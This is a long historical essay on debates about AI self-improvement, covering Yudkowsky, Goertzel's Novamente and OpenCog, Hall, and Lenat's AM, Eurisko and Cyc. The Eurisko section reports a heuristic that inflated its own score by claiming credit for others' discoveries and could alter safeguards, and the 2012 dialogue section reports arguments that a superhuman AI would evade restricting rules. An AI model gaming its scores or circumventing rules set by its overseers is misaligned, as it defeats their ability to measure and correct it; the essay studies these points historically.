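Yudkowsky's sequence for self-improvement begins with an AI that applies a few rigid routines everywhere it can and then has nothing left to do. In the next epoch it searches for improvements. More computing power sometimes lets it find more, but the computing needed rises exponentially. If each further improvement takes ten times as much computing as the one before, a computer a thousand times more powerful finds only about three more. Later, the AI programs well enough to see many possible improvements at any time, though perhaps only minor ones,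 and it seldom runs out before its programmers make it more intelligent. At this point only the programmers' work is powerful enough to reveal whole new classes of improvement. In the last epoch he listed, the AI's own changes sometimes do so too.

Yudkowsky describes who drives progress as a sequence of epochs. In the first, the AI helps a programmer no more than an ordinary compiler does. In the second, it learns to improve a handful of its own components, but this is useful only as a measure of progress and does not noticeably speed up the project. In the third, the AI may have taken over a significant part of the work, and may even depend on its own programming skill to keep functioning, but almost all overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it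 or have more time. On this account, the share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to how far it drives its own development.

Yudkowsky distinguished tool-level, prehuman and infrahuman AI by overall intelligence. An infrahuman AI has a mind of the same basic character as a human one but is substantially less intelligent, though it may excel in a few areas where it has a special sense. His test was whether people who talk to the AI recognize a mind on the other end. An AI that cannot communicate even in a primitive way, and cannot learn to, does not qualify as infrahuman.

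### How close this is to Goertzel

Yudkowsky's account of the early stages is much closer to Goertzel's than their exchange in June 2002 suggests. Both men expected people to do most of the work for a long time and self-redesign to come late. Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI "only begins to yield benefits" once there is some intelligence to use, and he spent most of the paper on how to build that intelligence. He described a chicken-and-egg limit, since a weak AI can understand only small parts of any complex system, including itself. Programmers would have to give it simple parts to work on, supply a clear measure of success, and probably explain the purpose. To use such explanations, the AI would already need some ability to learn from people.

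General intelligence is different from understanding human knowledge, however. Yudkowsky's AI would get its first experience from small virtual worlds, such as the billiard table or the Go board, and could become intelligent to some degree without having read anything. He was also wary of giving it ready-made knowledge. If programmers write a concept directly into the AI, its other parts may be unable to modify the concept, a problem he called opacity. The AI will also have missed what it would have learned while developing the concept itself, a problem he called isolation. A student who memorizes the compound interest formula without understanding percentages has a similar problem, because she can apply it but cannot adapt it when the bank changes its terms.

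These problems seem less serious for Goertzel's plan, in which the AI forms its own concepts while solving problems with people. But Yudkowsky's AI would not need books early on, and the two men did differ on that point.

### Past the human level

The listed epochs all stop short of human level because, Yudkowsky said, AI researchers had become very reluctant to discuss anything beyond it after earlier claims of human equivalence had failed. He then described what the lists left out. The AI would come to contribute as much to its own development as the programmers did, and then more. Its self-improvement would become open-ended, meaning that by the time it had made all the improvements it could see, it would be intelligent enough to see new ones.

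He compared the process to a row of dominoes, in which the effect of one push depends on how the dominoes stand. A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose each improvement leads on average to r further improvements of the same size. If r is less than 1, a single improvement by the programmers produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

improvements. With r at 0.1 the total is about 1.1, so the AI's contribution hardly matters. At 0.9 the total is 10, and most of the progress comes from the AI, but it still dies out unless the programmers do more. At 1 or above the sum has no limit. A small change in the AI's ability could therefore make a very large difference, though only near that threshold. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement was, or how fast progress would be after it.

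He was more confident that AI would not stay near human level for long. More hardware, faster thinking, new senses and better design could all carry it further, and he thought it would be too much of a coincidence for all of these routes to close at exactly human level. By his figures, evolution took five million years to increase the capacity of the prefrontal cortex sixfold relative to other primates, while computing power, doubling every eighteen months, grows sixfold in 3.9 years. He also thought that an AI's abilities would be too uneven for "human-equivalent" ever to describe it well.

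The argument from coincidence works well against a permanent ceiling at human level, but less well against a temporary slowdown there. Human level need not be an arbitrary point for an AI that learns mainly from people, since its progress might slow as it ran out of things they could teach it. Yudkowsky could set this possibility aside because his AI would learn mostly from its own experiments.

### The objection that programming requires general intelligence

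*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, an organization concerned with nanotechnology and AI, develops Finney's doubt into a full objection. It probably dates from late 2009, because in the institute's archive it comes between a post that quotes a column of 7 November 2009 and an obituary of the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who died on 7 December. J. Storrs Hall very probably wrote it, since another post from the same weeks refers to his book *Beyond AI* as the writer's own. The objection ends with "to be continued", but the next post in the archive is on a different subject.

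Hall called programming "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could not do it unless the general problem of AI had been solved. He conceded that computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping, but argued that the hard part is designing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to simulate, analyse or control. His evidence was automatic programming, a branch of AI that tried to turn the kind of specifications given to human developers into working programs, and disappeared in the 1980s. One of his mentors had worked on the last such project and believed it failed because a machine could not understand the specifications without general AI. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) had already reported a similar diagnosis from Lou Steinberg, who held that understanding a specification takes arbitrary knowledge of the real world, even when the specification is much simpler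 than the program. For example, a clinic can ask in one sentence for software that reminds patients of their appointments, but the programmer has to know that nobody wants a reminder at three in the morning.

If Hall was right, an AI would need a good deal of human knowledge before it could program well, and Goertzel's order would hold for understanding code as well as for redesigning itself.

He also pointed out that people already improve exponentially at programming, through better languages and new ideas, and that nobody had shown why rearranging the brain's machinery would work better. This is a fair challenge. He was less convincing when he argued that people would have to understand how programming works before they could build an AI that programs, and that they did not understand it. Builders can make a system that learns a skill they cannot explain. Yudkowsky could not easily make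 this reply, because he had told Goertzel that nothing would happen unless the builder knew in advance how the learning would work.

The best reply to Hall is that Yudkowsky had described the codic cortex as a sense that can do nothing without the rest of the mind, whereas Hall treated it as an organ that programs better than the whole mind does anything else. The relevant comparison is therefore between two minds of equal general intelligence, only one of which perceives code directly. Hall had accepted in 2007 that a properly structured AI would probably program better than a human of otherwise comparable abilities. Some programs also don't depend on knowledge of the outside world. An AI that speeds up its own memory search needs to know about memory search, but it can measure the result without knowing anything about clinics or patients.

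This reply supports the claim that an AI could be good at code early on, but it gives much less support to the claim that the AI could redesign itself early on. Hall observed that to improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to do better than a whole sector of the world's most intelligent people, each of whom has spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques involved. A sense for code would not supply those techniques, so the AI would have to learn them from people or rediscover them.

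Hall predicted in 2007, from similar considerations, that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Language models have since proved him wrong about programming. He also argued that self-improvement could compound without limit only when there was a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so a takeoff would be slower than people feared. This argument does not depend on his forecast about programmers, because a machine can be an excellent programmer and still be unable to do the work of a scientific community.

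## Proposals to teach a machine as a child is taught

If an AI has to learn thousands of techniques from people, as Hall thought, somebody has to find a way of teaching it. Alan Turing proposed one in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He began by estimating the cost of doing without a teacher. As Hall reports, Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write an adult mind, provided they never had to throw anything away. That comes to

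60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion

digits, and Hall suspects that a billion was too low.

Turing's quicker method was to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so there would be little to program. Hall estimates that the education would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1 per cent of the 3,000 person-years the direct method takes. Even a full-time teacher would stay under 1 per cent. But the comparison leaves out the work of writing the child program, and the saving depends on that work being as small as Turing hoped.

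Hall adds a reason to start with a child machine even if programmers could write an adult one. Adults keep learning and forming concepts, so a complete adult program would need the ability to learn anyway, and it could use that ability to acquire the rest. A child machine would learn much from its teachers long before it could do its programmers' work, an order that Goertzel later defended.

In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people would improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. If I tell a colleague that the bank closes at noon on Saturday, she may move an errand to the morning, and I don't need to know how her memory works or which of her plans the fact affects. McCarthy wanted a program that could take advice in the same way. According to Hall, the proposal led to a lot of work on logic and planning, including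 work on a well-known puzzle in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas to reach them. But the Advice Taker never showed the general ability to learn that was its purpose.

Hall found that the early programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their builders had chosen beforehand, while the more general programs "learned" only in the sense that somebody programmed them. After decades of such results, some researchers began to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that many particular learning machines had stopped improving, but he did not think this proved that all possible ones would.

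### Experiential interactive learning

Advice helps only a listener who already understands a good deal, and Goertzel planned to supply that understanding through shared experience. In his method, experiential interactive learning, the AI and its human teachers control bodies in a simulated world and talk about what happens there. He defended the general idea in the June 2002 thread. *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente* (Goertzel, 2004) describes the actual lessons, which were meant to give Novamente a full working knowledge of English and the ability to modify and improve parts of its own source code.

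Novamente could already form plausible interpretations of a limited range of English sentences, and Goertzel thought that ordinary programming could take it further. He doubted that programming could teach it prepositions, because "toward" and "around" make little sense to a system that has never seen anything move. So in the first lessons a Teacher would describe every movement, as in "Novababy walked toward the wall." The Teacher would then ask a second human-controlled figure, the Student, where Novababy had walked, so that the AI would hear a good answer before it had to give one. Goertzel borrowed this arrangement from animal psychologists who had used two trainers to teach parrots to talk, with one trainer behaving like a very clever parrot. The trainers swapped roles from time to time so that the bird could learn both.

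Later the AI would learn to carry out tasks, such as going into another room and bringing back the first red object it finds there. It could try procedures and receive a score for each. The teacher could also explain the task in words (find a doorway, go through it, look around for something red), or supply a program for some of the steps and leave the AI to work out the others. The AI would then explain the program in English, and the teacher would correct its explanation.

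For these exchanges, Goertzel wanted an editor that showed a plain English description above each line of code. His examples include a program for the factorial of j, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j, so the factorial of 4 is 24. The code is correct, but the English descriptions contain errors. One says that the loop runs from 1 to 9, and another that it runs from 1 to j + 1. A pupil who followed the first would get 362,880 for the factorial of 4, and one who followed the second would get 120.

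These are surely slips, but they show why a learner needs both kinds of understanding. An AI that trusted the English would learn the wrong procedure. It could run the code and discover that the two disagree, but it would still need to know what a factorial is to decide which to correct.

Goertzel called English "a critical part" of his approach to teaching Novamente to modify itself. Self-modification would depend on language, but he expected the two abilities to grow together, because the AI would also improve its English by describing complicated procedures. This is more plausible than the simpler order he had defended in 2002. Novamente would learn to change only the code for its thinking, perception and action. The rest resembled an operating system, and he believed the AI could become drastically more intelligent without changing it.

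### The ladder and the preschool

Goertzel (2007) organized the lessons into stages adapted from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development. An AI would start at an infant stage and then acquire a richer set of mental representations and operations. It would next learn to reason abstractly and form hypotheses, and later to reflect and fully understand itself. Goertzel added a stage beyond any that people reach, in which the AI can completely modify its own mind. He wanted to ensure that the system mastered each stage before it moved on to the next.

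Goertzel also described a mechanism that might help Novamente climb the ladder. If it often used its concepts of cat, mouse, tail and fur together, it would create a new concept, "cat-related", for use in further reasoning. By applying the same process to its own behaviour, it would build an explicit model of itself, and Goertzel thought that reflective awareness could grow out of this feedback. Such a model might still be far from the top of the ladder, since people can know that they forget names without knowing how to build a better memory.

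Full self-modification comes last on the ladder only because Goertzel put it there. Children go through Piaget's stages with human brains and bodies, and a machine might do well at a late stage while still being hopeless at an early one. Goertzel later put his name to a more cautious view. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), twelve researchers, including Goertzel and Hall, used Piaget's stages to lay out a roadmap but declined to say in what order a machine should acquire its abilities. Some research programmes began with perception and movement and others with language and inference, and the group did not want to favour either. This shows that researchers who shared a goal had not agreed on an order, but because their reason was partly diplomatic, it doesn't show that the order is unimportant.

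The roadmap includes a preschool for AI, either in a virtual world or with a robot. It would have a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, balls to kick and throw, and a corner for acting out roles. The group hoped to keep the variety of a human preschool without copying it exactly, since a robot's body can do different things from a child's. They also quoted Turing's suggestion to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's.

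Some of their sample tasks test quite directly whether a machine can learn from people. In one, the AI has to build something out of blocks, such as a pyramid, and passes if it learns faster from imitation, reward and spoken instruction together than from imitation and reward alone. This comparison isolates what the words contribute. In another, Sam leaves the room and Ben moves a ball from the red box to the blue one. The AI has to say where Sam will think the ball is, which it can't do if it assumes everyone else knows what it knows. At a later stage, the AI has to solve problems from a textbook with techniques it learned from the same textbook. This task comes close to testing what I have called comprehension of human knowledge.

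The hardest practical test is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, and work equipment it may never have seen. It may ask the householder questions but not receive physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes.

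None of the sample tasks requires the AI to write a program, let alone improve itself. Yet the roadmap's first requirement is that nobody should have to reprogram the system for a new task, and the group added that any changes to its structure must come from the system itself. They therefore expected some self-modification but proposed no way to measure it. A machine could pass every sample task without settling Goertzel and Yudkowsky's disagreement about self-redesign.

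### What came of Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel described the lessons for Novababy in August 2004, before anyone had taught one. He said that evolution gives babies a framework for learning and memory, whereas Novamente's programmers had to build one before the lessons could start. They had implemented roughly half the design, up from about 30 per cent in September 2003, and he hoped to begin the first experiments late in 2004. At that pace, they would have needed a little over two more years to finish the design.

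Early in 2007 Goertzel described Novamente as "still at the infantile stage". He thought a fully functional artificial infant was about a year away with a bit more funding, and estimated the remaining work at seven to ten person-years. The following year his team released much of the system as open-source software under the name OpenCog. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012), Goertzel judged the OpenCog design to be "maybe 50% implemented". The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since the design had changed in the meantime. But more than seven years after the first estimate, Goertzel still said the AI's education would begin once the programming was finished.

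*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) credits Novamente with research papers and limited practical uses, especially in language processing and signal analysis. It acknowledges that OpenCog was hard to use and to run at a large scale. When two developers connected OpenCog to a deep-learning library, it was considerably slower than the neural networks it was supposed to work with. By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild it almost from scratch. The result was Hyperon, which the team still described in October 2023 as software in progress. They continued to expect human-level AI to come from a mixture of independent learning and human education, and did not believe that a system centred on language models would reach it.

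This history suggests that the learner was very hard to build, though Turing had hoped that part would be easy. It provides little evidence about whether Goertzel's lessons would have worked, because for most of that time no system was ready to take them. It also does not confirm Yudkowsky's prediction that "nothing will happen" when such a system watches people think.

### Whether a machine toddler could redesign itself

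Under Goertzel's plan, an AI would know something of the human world long before it could redesign itself. People at Yudkowsky's institute thought the interval might be very short. Goertzel later replied that the first human-level AIs would not be smart enough to modify themselves into something massively more intelligent. He wrote that every AGI researcher he knew could see this, and that the only people he knew who gave even a toddler-level AI a meaningful chance of such self-modification were associated with the institute.

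The answer conflates a toddler-level AI with a human-level one, and the two differ a great deal. A toddler probably could not redesign its own mind, but a human-level AI might be as capable as the people who built it, who know how to make at least some improvements to it. Goertzel could reply that a typical adult knows nothing about AI research, and that even experts improve their systems slowly. This is reasonable, but the obstacle is then training and time, and a human-level machine might get through its training quickly.

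Commenters on LessWrong objected that he was generalizing from human beings. They argued that a machine's source code would be much easier to understand than a brain, and that some existing programs already handled code better than people in certain respects. They also considered the label "toddler-level" misleading, because an AI that resembled a toddler by one measure might be far above any adult by another.

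I think they were right about the label. A system that can't tell where Sam will look for the ball may still be able to check a million lines of code for null pointers in a morning. But being good with code doesn't mean it can redesign itself, and the commenters still needed to show that a machine toddler would have whatever human AI researchers lacked.

They also replied that toddlers do modify themselves, since they grow into adults, some of whom start AI companies. A different commenter answered that this was only growth and learning, and that self-modification means understanding the basic architecture of one's own mind and improving it on purpose. Goertzel had complained that people at the institute used the term too loosely, because nearly all learning involves some self-modification and the two are hard to distinguish precisely.

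### Where learning ends and self-programming begins

In 2011, Goertzel tried to say where learning ends and self-programming begins. He had meant to write a workshop paper about how OpenCog might program itself, but the more he thought about the topic, the less sure he was of the distinction. We might ordinarily say that a system learns when it changes what it knows, and programs itself when it changes the machinery that uses that knowledge. *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* points out that different designers put the boundary between machinery and knowledge in different places.

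Goertzel imagined two systems, A and B. B's builders make ten thinking processes part of its fixed architecture. A's builders give it only a simple environment for running such processes, then load the same ten as content. If both systems improve one of the processes in the same way, the change counts as self-programming in B but only as learning in A. OpenCog's programmers could face the same choice within a single system. They could write its method of inference in C++, which the system could not yet modify through learning, or in a slower language that the system treats as part of its knowledge. Goertzel concluded that improving the method would be fundamentally the same act in either case.

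His solution was to make the distinction one of degree. For a feature x of the system and a period of time T,

self-programming(x, T) = amount of learning about x during T × intelligence-criticality of x during T

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Suppose we score both factors from 0 to 1. An AI that learns a bus timetable might get 0.8 for learning and 0.01 for criticality, which gives 0.008. If it improves the way it weighs conflicting evidence, it might get 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.18. The second counts as self-programming more than twenty times as much, even though the AI learned less. (I have made these numbers up. The two factors also overlap, since Goertzel measures the amount of learning partly by the gain in intelligence that goes with it.)

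The definition works equally well for A and B, because it doesn't depend on where their builders drew the line. But it complicates Goertzel's own prediction about the order. When an AI gets better at turning sentences into usable knowledge, its intelligence may rise a great deal. Learning to read would then be self-programming to a high degree, even if no C++ changed. The definition also supports the commenter who said that toddlers modify themselves, since a child who learns to speak changes something on which most of her later intelligence depends. Goertzel can still say that an AI will understand human knowledge well before it can change itself drastically and deliberately, which was all he had claimed in 2002, but he can no longer say that the first ability includes none of the second.

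Towards the end of the paper he asks whether an AI needs special mechanisms for learning about its most critical features, or whether its general learning mechanisms are enough. OpenCog's designers assumed the general ones were enough, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a special sense for code. If OpenCog's designers were right, an AI that had become good at learning from teachers would already have the general means to work on itself, and would mainly need to learn what to change. Human knowledge would still come first, but the delay afterwards might be shorter than Goertzel suggests when he calls the problem very hard.

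Hyperon separates programs from facts even less. Both are made of the same kind of expressions and can be kept in a single store, the Atomspace. The store might contain the statements that Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, along with a program that searches it for robots, and another program could rewrite any of the three. Alexey Potapov, one of the developers, said they designed a new language for this purpose because the system could not reason about code written in an ordinary language such as Python.

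### The dialogue of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, corresponded with Goertzel between January and May 2012. Goertzel told him that a finished OpenCog would be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" and would need to learn about the world, humanity and itself. Goertzel thus conceded much of what the LessWrong commenters had said about machine toddlers. The commenters were worried about a savant that was gifted at programming.

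They disagreed more sharply about Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", an AI much more intelligent than humans that would watch over people and hold off more dangerous developments. Muehlhauser and a co-author had suggested that its builders would first have to make sure its goals survived radical self-modification. Goertzel answered that the builders could give it an architecture that wasn't oriented towards radical self-modification. Muehlhauser found the AI researcher Steve Omohundro more persuasive. Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs would want to improve themselves because this would help them achieve almost any goal. Goertzel thought this argument held only for separate AIs that compete for resources.

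In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser replied that a superhuman system would try to get around any rule that restricted it, whether or not it faced competition. He argued that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, and that a superhuman one would realize it could achieve them better by avoiding such rules.

This is an argument about what an AI would want, so it doesn't address the claim that a toddler would lack the ability. The Nanny is supposed to be much smarter than the people who built it, so Goertzel could not argue that it would lack the ability, and had to rely on its architecture instead. His paper of the year before makes this harder, because if no clear line separates learning from self-programming, it is difficult to see how builders could let an AI learn freely and still keep it from changing the things its intelligence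 most depends on. They might be able to limit how fast it changed them, but Goertzel did not explain how.

Goertzel ended the dialogue by admitting that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition". He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. The toddler argument also relies more on intuition than on reason. Goertzel supported it by saying that every AGI researcher he knew could see it was true. This is evidence that they shared an intuition, but none of them had yet built a toddler-level AGI.

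## Eurisko and Cyc: self-modification that stalled and the turn to human knowledge

The dispute over machine toddlers relied on intuition partly because few programs had usefully modified themselves. The best-known exception was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s. Yudkowsky had used it as evidence that an AI could learn by studying its own code. Lenat came to nearly the opposite conclusion and spent most of his later career putting human knowledge into a machine by hand.

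Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that looked for new concepts in mathematics. AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It used some heuristics to propose things to investigate and others to judge how interesting the results were. AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it had a definition of a more general concept and could start looking for examples.

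AM got from sets to arithmetic in this way. Haase, at MIT, recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM could open up new areas but could not find new heuristics suited to them. Lenat's first response was to have the program discover heuristics too. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) called the slow work of getting experts' knowledge into programs a bottleneck, and proposed learning by discovery as a long-range solution.

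### How Eurisko made and tested a rule

Eurisko stores everything it works with as units, which are records with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a game has slots for its range and the damage it does. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for the conditions it checks and the actions it takes. Since heuristics have the same form as other concepts, one heuristic can alter another the same way it alters a weapon. Lenat also used units to represent the kinds of slot and the loop that chooses what to do next.

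Lenat describes one cycle that began with a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful. Under a second heuristic, anything used often and successfully was worth generalizing. Eurisko therefore added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda, a ranked list of things to do. When the task came up, a third heuristic changed an AND in one of H12's conditions to OR.

Each of Eurisko's heuristics has a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it is. The change affected the quick test. The new version, H12′, passed that test much more often than H12 but passed the slower one no more often, so it only wasted time. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One forbade changing AND to OR in any condition, another forbade generalizing the quick test, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most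 of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko applied each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

This is recursive improvement on a small scale, because the surviving rules changed how Eurisko made later ones. The effect was larger in a simulation of evolving animals, which hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly once Eurisko's heuristics guided them. Eurisko had learned, for example, that an animal less able to defend itself should also become more alert to predators.

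Eurisko also scored each unit from 0 to 1,000 for its usefulness to the program, taking account of how much computing time the unit had wasted and how many fruitful analogies it had led to. When Eurisko tried to draw analogies between a game's energy gun and other weapons, little came of it, and the gun's usefulness score fell from 500 to 400. The gun's separate score for value in battle fell from 500 to 100 because, in simulations, enough armour made ships immune to it.

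### The Traveller tournaments

Those simulations were preparation for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules for building and fighting the ships ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 units by hand to represent the rules, and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most human players would bring.

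Eurisko varied the fleet and fought simulated battles. After each one, it listed the differences between the two sides and proposed several rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

The fleet that emerged had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire sank 15 of these ships and 5 of the enemy's 20, leaving 81 against 15. Three exchanges later, the count was 46 against 1. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the weaknesses it had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. At least one of its heuristics,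 to choose a design that is nearly but not quite extreme, still worked under the new rules.

Much of this success came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight as before. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players borrowed ideas from real warfare. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a machine could do well in a self-contained world before it knew much about ours, although Eurisko still needed Lenat to read the rulebooks.

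He also did much of the work after that. The simulations took 1,300 hours of computing time, much of it overnight, and each morning he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. His impression, which is the only basis for the figures, was that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and he said neither could have won alone. Because he corrected the rules every morning, the victories can't show how far Eurisko would have got by itself.

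### What happened when Eurisko changed its own code

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a score of 999, and Lenat could not see why. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this sort of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

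This bears out O'Regan's 1999 objection to Yudkowsky. A self-improving program needs a standard of success, and if it can rewrite that standard, it may raise its score without getting better. The same problem has recurred in present-day programs that edit their own code.

Eurisko had limited success at ordinary programming. Lisp has two tests for whether things are the same. EQ checks whether they are a single object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate objects with the same contents. Eurisko found that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and because EQ is faster, it began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most introduced bugs because the program now treated matching copies as different. Eurisko did find a flaw in its version of Lisp. Adding an EQ test to the start of EQUAL should not have made EQUAL faster, but it did, and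 the language was corrected as a result.

Lenat also wanted Eurisko to rewrite its main control loop, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed Eurisko's inadequate grasp of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko could inspect and change its own code years before any machine could read a textbook, yet it was far from able to redesign itself. This is good evidence that access to one's own code is not enough for self-redesign. It does not refute Yudkowsky's proposal, because Eurisko had nothing like the sense for code he proposed. Eurisko's changes succeeded only where Lenat's team had broken a function into small pieces and labelled the purpose of each, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would have had to perceive those purposes for itself.

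### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced much of the trouble to how the programs stored their concepts. AM had done well because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. Useful mathematical ideas often have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition had a good chance of producing another useful idea.

Short definitions are much easier to find by blind search than long ones. If a language has 20 symbols and a program tries 1,000 strings per second, it can try every string of three symbols in 8 seconds, but would need about 130,000 years to try every string of twelve. AM's heuristics made its search far less blind than this, but it faced a similar problem. As it built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes to them stopped producing anything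 useful.

Heuristics were worse from the start, because changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of these blocks were more than a page long. Lenat and his colleagues gradually divided the blocks among many specialized slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old methods of combining and altering code then began to work on heuristics too. But Eurisko needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found, so someone, or the program itself, had to keep adding to the vocabulary of slots. The conference version of Lenat and Brown's paper treats this as no less serious a bottleneck than getting knowledge from people, and describes attempts to have Eurisko find suitable slots automatically.

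Eurisko made only modest progress in mathematics, even with the better vocabulary. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because earlier mathematicians had left little that was easy to find, or because he had organized the material too rigidly.

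By 1987 Lenat had a different explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) reported that the programs had ultimately been limited by their small store of initial knowledge, not by computing time or the need to learn new representations. They called this a Catch-22, because a learner that knows very little can't expect to learn a lot quickly. It has trouble telling which of its generalizations are worth keeping. Evolution has given human babies brains prepared to learn many of the simple facts worth knowing, and senses that filter what reaches them, so even they don't start from nothing.

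Lenat (1989) argued more generally in *When Will Machines Learn?* that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn. If this is right, a program that works only on itself will run out of material to learn from and stall, however cleverly it modifies its rules.

The argument is plausible, but Lenat's experiments did not establish it. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. He argued that the field needed such studies to learn from its successes. An obvious experiment would have been to give copies of Eurisko different amounts of knowledge and see when each one stalled.

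The kind of knowledge they got would also have mattered. When Eurisko broke its own control loop, it had too little expertise in programming and learning. Common knowledge, such as the fact that water flows downhill, would hardly have helped. The failure is therefore more direct evidence for teaching a machine what programmers know than for teaching it what everybody knows.

### Hand entry, then reading, then discovery

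Besides Eurisko, Lenat and Feigenbaum also cited Dendral in their case for broad knowledge. Dendral is a program that works out the structure of molecules from measurements. For one compound, it found 42,867,912 possible structures when it considered only how atoms could be arranged in space. Basic chemistry and the interpretation of a mass spectrum reduced this to about a million. When the programmers added experts' rules for reading a further measurement, only one structure remained.

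This shows the value of specialist knowledge, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program would also need general knowledge, especially to understand language. In one of their examples, Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, although the text doesn't state either fact. A program without such background knowledge would understand too little of a book to learn much from it, so it could not acquire that knowledge by reading.

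They proposed to break this circle in three stages. People would first enter a large amount of common knowledge into the machine by hand. Once it knew enough, it would learn faster by reading and by talking to people. When it reached the limit of human knowledge, it would have to learn by discovery, through its own research. This reversed Lenat's position of 1980, when discovery was supposed to relieve people of entering knowledge.

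The plan covered "the coming three decades". Hand entry and reading might take about ten years each, so counting from 1987, reading would have taken over in about 1997 and discovery in about 2007. Lenat and Feigenbaum also suggested they might complete the programme by the end of the century, which doesn't fit these dates. They ranked their claims by how strongly they believed them and put the timetable last.

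Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage, entering just under a million frames (records much like Eurisko's units), would take ten years, $50 million and 200 person-years of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that allows 24 minutes per frame. The figure of a million came from several rough calculations. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. In another, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour until they grow up, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed. They thought that 20 to 50 per cent of this knowledge might be enough.

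The sequence puts understanding human knowledge before doing original research, as Goertzel later did, but gives self-redesign a smaller role. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that methods of reasoning are just more knowledge, and that intelligence requires no sophisticated new control machinery. On that view, a machine could become much more intelligent by reading about better methods, without a separate breakthrough in rewriting itself.

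### What became of Cyc

Lenat had already begun the first stage in 1984 with a project called Cyc. *CYC*, by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, describes a plan to build its store of facts and heuristics over the coming decade. The team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writers had left out. If an article said that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal, they would enter the unstated fact that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. Where possible, they then generalized it to other commercial processes.

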